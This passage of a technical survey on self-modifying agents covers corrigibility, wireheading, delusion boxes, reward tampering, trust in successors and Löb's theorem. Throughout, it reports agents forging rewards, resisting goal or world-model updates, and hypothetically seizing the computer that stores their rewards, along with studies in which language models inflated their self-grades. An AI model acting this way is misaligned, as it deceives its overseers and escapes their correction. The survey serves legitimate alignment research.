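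The method has other limits. An agent still has no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates if the action leaves it no worse off, so designers must ensure that every such action leaves it at least slightly worse off. The method protects only the update channels that designers have designated, and an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update. In the comments on *defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the method, a reader also objected that during training the agent must first learn what its actions are worth when it refuses updates, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would shorten this stage, and that training outside a simulation is a problem for advanced AI in general.

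A corrigible agent could also build a successor that is not corrigible. Hudson extends the method to penalise this, but the extension assumes that designers already know which actions create such successors.

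## Wireheading and tiling: two problems the theorem does not solve

A realistic agent keeps acting on u1, but u1 scores only the percepts the agent receives. In the chess example, u1 is the reward in the latest percept, so an agent that forges its percepts can satisfy u1 without changing it. Everitt and colleagues reserve *wireheading* for subverting evidence or reward in this way, and treat it as a separate problem from self-modification. Many other authors also use the word for rewriting one's own reward function.

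### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau introduced a simple model of forged percepts. A *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that the box applies to every observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

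Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Displays the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
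| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box whenever it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), and it may also use it at lower probabilities. With r = 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

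The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it gains only from observations it could not predict, and a program it wrote cannot supply these for long. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that plans with a correct model of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

### Why a realistic agent may still forge its reward

In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that Theorem 16 does not stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it gives reward when the agent is not winning. The theorem compares successors, and altering the program is an action on the world. With the invented numbers used earlier, honest play forever is worth 6. One more good move followed by a forged reward of 1 at every later step is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, judged entirely by u1. The realistic agent therefore forges the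 reward, and its successors continue to do so because they also act optimally for u1.

This agent performs very well by the paper's measure, which is expected u1-utility. The mistaken assumption is that u1 captures what the designers want.

A designer could make u1 depend on the agent's actions as well, and give 0 to any history in which the agent tampered with the board. Everitt and colleagues mention this as an advantage of general utility functions over plain reward. But the designer would have to recognise every sequence of actions that amounts to tampering, including those that only the agent is clever enough to find.

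### The companion paper's remedy

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter propose a constraint that needs no such list. Their agent has beliefs about an unknown true utility function over states of the world and treats reward as evidence about that function.

This alone does not help, because the agent can arrange the evidence to favour an easy goal. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which scores a loss at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and forges a reward of 1, only the perverse function fits the evidence. The agent will then be sure that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. They prove that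 such an agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does.

Their constraint compares two of the agent's beliefs. Let B(r | s) be the probability the agent assigns to observing reward r in state s, and let C(r | s) be the probability it assigns to r being the true utility of s. An action is *consistency-preserving* if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state the action might lead to. In the example, the agent is certain that it will observe a reward of 1 after the forgery, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to the true utility of losing being 1. These probabilities differ, so the agent may not take the action.

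Once the agent has only consistency-preserving actions to choose from, the evidence it expects to see cannot shift its beliefs in a direction known beforehand. If C(u) is its present probability for utility function u, and C(u | s, r) its probability after seeing reward r in state s, then

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The value of an action therefore reduces to the expected utility of the resulting state, averaged over the utility functions the agent now thinks possible. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It still learns from the reward it receives, and it has no reason to switch off that learning, because it scores outcomes by what it will believe after seeing the reward.

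Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four ways of altering the reward or leaving it alone. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a false reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states where the reward was accurate.

The constraint removes the agent's motive for forging rewards but does not rule out every forgery. If the agent reaches the neutral position and jams its reward sensor at 0, it sees the reward it should have seen anyway, so the constraint allows the action. The larger difficulty is getting the two beliefs, B and C, to match wherever the reward is not forged. Everitt and Hutter sketch a way to derive C from B using a few states that the designer knows are free of forgery, but they leave open how much error the method tolerates.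 They also prove their result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the rule that turns information into reward from falsifying the information. A self-driving car might falsify the information by exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. Current-reward-function optimisation removes an agent's motive to change the rule, but the agent can still gain by feeding the rule false inputs.

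They consider two remedies for false inputs. One is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function could give reward only while the agent follows that policy. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knew the policy could usually program it directly.

The more practical remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent is meant to collect diamonds but can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the camera image will count the pictures. But the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see once the pictures come off, so a reward function based on its beliefs can count only the real ones.

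However, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If further training changes how the agent encodes them, an unchanged reward function may treat a belief as its opposite. An agent that foresees this has reason to resist updates to its world model, just as the realistic agent resists updates to its goal. Designers can remove that motive by making the agent ignore future changes to its world model when it plans.

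### Do trained systems seek reward?

All these remedies assume an agent that wants high reward. The 2016 paper holds that reinforcement learning produces such agents, specifically hedonistic ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues defend a version of this claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They compare a trained AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it has grown into a grizzly.

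They argue that the computer storing an AI's rewards is part of the world the AI acts on. Under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run reward is therefore to seize control of that computer and stop anyone from interfering. An AI that never had the chance to tamper during training could still work this out. Every past success ended with a high number in a certain memory location, so the AI could correctly conclude that writing the number there itself would work at least as well.

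Such an AI does not have to be hedonistic. If its goal is a high number in that memory location, it can keep that goal forever and judge every plan by it, as a realistic agent does. It would then be dangerous for the reason given in the footnote about the chessboard, and we would not need Theorem 14 to explain the danger.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the inference that a trained system wants whatever maximises its reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Training strengthens whatever computation led to reward, so a system trained to fetch pizza may come to care about pizza and need not care about the reward signal. In 2023 Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from past rewards.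 The argument does not cover agents that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, which are the kind the 2016 paper studies.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a policy-gradient method. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. Africa and Ting compared three conditions over 500 rounds of training:

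- In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed low, at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. The gap on summaries was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of that inflation was overconfidence that did not depend on the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

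*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents with bounded rewards, found that tampering displaced the task more completely. Agents that could tamper with their reward did so in all 80 runs across four settings. In one setting, only 1 of 20 such agents solved the task, whereas all 20 solved it when tampering was impossible.

In both experiments, the systems could tamper during training and received more reward when they did. Turner's account predicts that they would learn to tamper, so the results do not settle the dispute, which is about systems that get the chance only later.

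Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to Turner's test. They trained language models on invented documents that changed what the models believed the grader rewarded, so that it conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and then measured which the models followed. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader was 33 per cent in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 per cent in a version that they had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. This counts against a strong reading of Turner's thesis, although a model can seek to please a grader without seeking to take over the grading.

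### Trusting a successor

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent can tell what a successor would do. A real machine would have to check this, and the strictest way is by proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proof. As Hibbard (2014) describes it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, one part of the program acts normally while another searches for a proof that a rewrite would increase expected utility.

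If the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs, its future usefulness depends on whether those proofs can be trusted, so the old program must reason about the reliability of its successor's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A design *tiles* if an agent built on it will approve successors built on the same design, generation after generation, like tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward design does not tile.

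The obstacle is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states in a general form. Let T be a system of axioms at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then X is true". If T proves S, then it proves both "if S is provable, then X is true" and "S is provable", so it proves X. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if S is provable, then X is provable". By assumption, T also proves "if X is provable, then X is true". Together these imply "if S is provable, then X is true", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S and therefore, by the first argument, X.

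For an agent that acts only on proof, the consequences are as follows:

1. The agent takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot list everything the successor will do, so it must prove in general that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it has to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
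4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including harmful ones.
5. If T is sound, it cannot do that, so the agent can never approve the successor.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose T1 consists of T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 consists of T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on up to T5. An agent using T5 can trust a successor that uses T4, which can trust one that uses T3. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and an agent using T0 has no weaker system on the list to give its successor.

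Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), in both constructions each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the original agent still approves each action. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of its source code off limits.

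The obstacle also affects agents that reason about knowledge and belief instead of formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two that remain consistent. Hibbard doubts that proof offers much benefit here, because an agent has to assume prior probabilities about its environment, which makes its proofs about that environment no more reliable than statistical calculations.

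### Why the 2016 agent never meets Löb's theorem

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent chooses a successor at every step. Each name in the model stands for a definite policy, and the agent knows which one. It calculates the exact expected value of letting that policy take over, including the effects of all later rewrites. The agent doesn't have to trust the successor or prove anything general about it, because it has already considered everything the successor might do.

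If the names are computer programs, as the paper suggests, the agent would have to know what any program would do on any input, including whether it would ever produce an output. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. The model also leaves out the best reason for building a successor, that it might find good actions its builder could not. Theorem 16 establishes that an agent should want its successor to behave optimally for u1, but it does not address how an agent with limited computing power could verify that behaviour.

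### Tiling without proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximise expected utility under *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, a condition much like modification-independence. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

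Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying for a reason that applies equally to the 2016 paper. They accept what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict. An agent that fixes its whole policy in a single calculation has already chosen its successors' actions, so it does not need to trust them.

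They therefore turn to an agent that chooses its response to one situation at a time, without knowing what it will choose in others. Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, though it could do better by rewriting itself to press green both times.

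Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no strict preference for self-modification if such failures never occur. But they call this condition a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They then sketch results from more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons about its choices.

### Agents inside their environment

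The 2016 model descends from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. AIXI assumes it is outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews attempts to model AIXI as part of that world.

They think most highly of *reflective AIXI*, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ordinary AIXI is more powerful than any environment it can model, so it cannot represent a world that contains an agent like itself. Reflective AIXI can represent such a world by using an *oracle*. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. An algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely.

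Wyeth and Hutter also analyse *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. They prove that for some action sequences it never properly learns even an environment in which each percept copies the latest action. These sequences are incomputable and chosen to make it fail, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. With a standard correction to its probabilities, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes.

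Even reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main limitation, and a serious one, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a more capable one. Much of the benefit of self-improvement comes from thinking faster or further, which doesn't help an agent that can already compute everything it needs.
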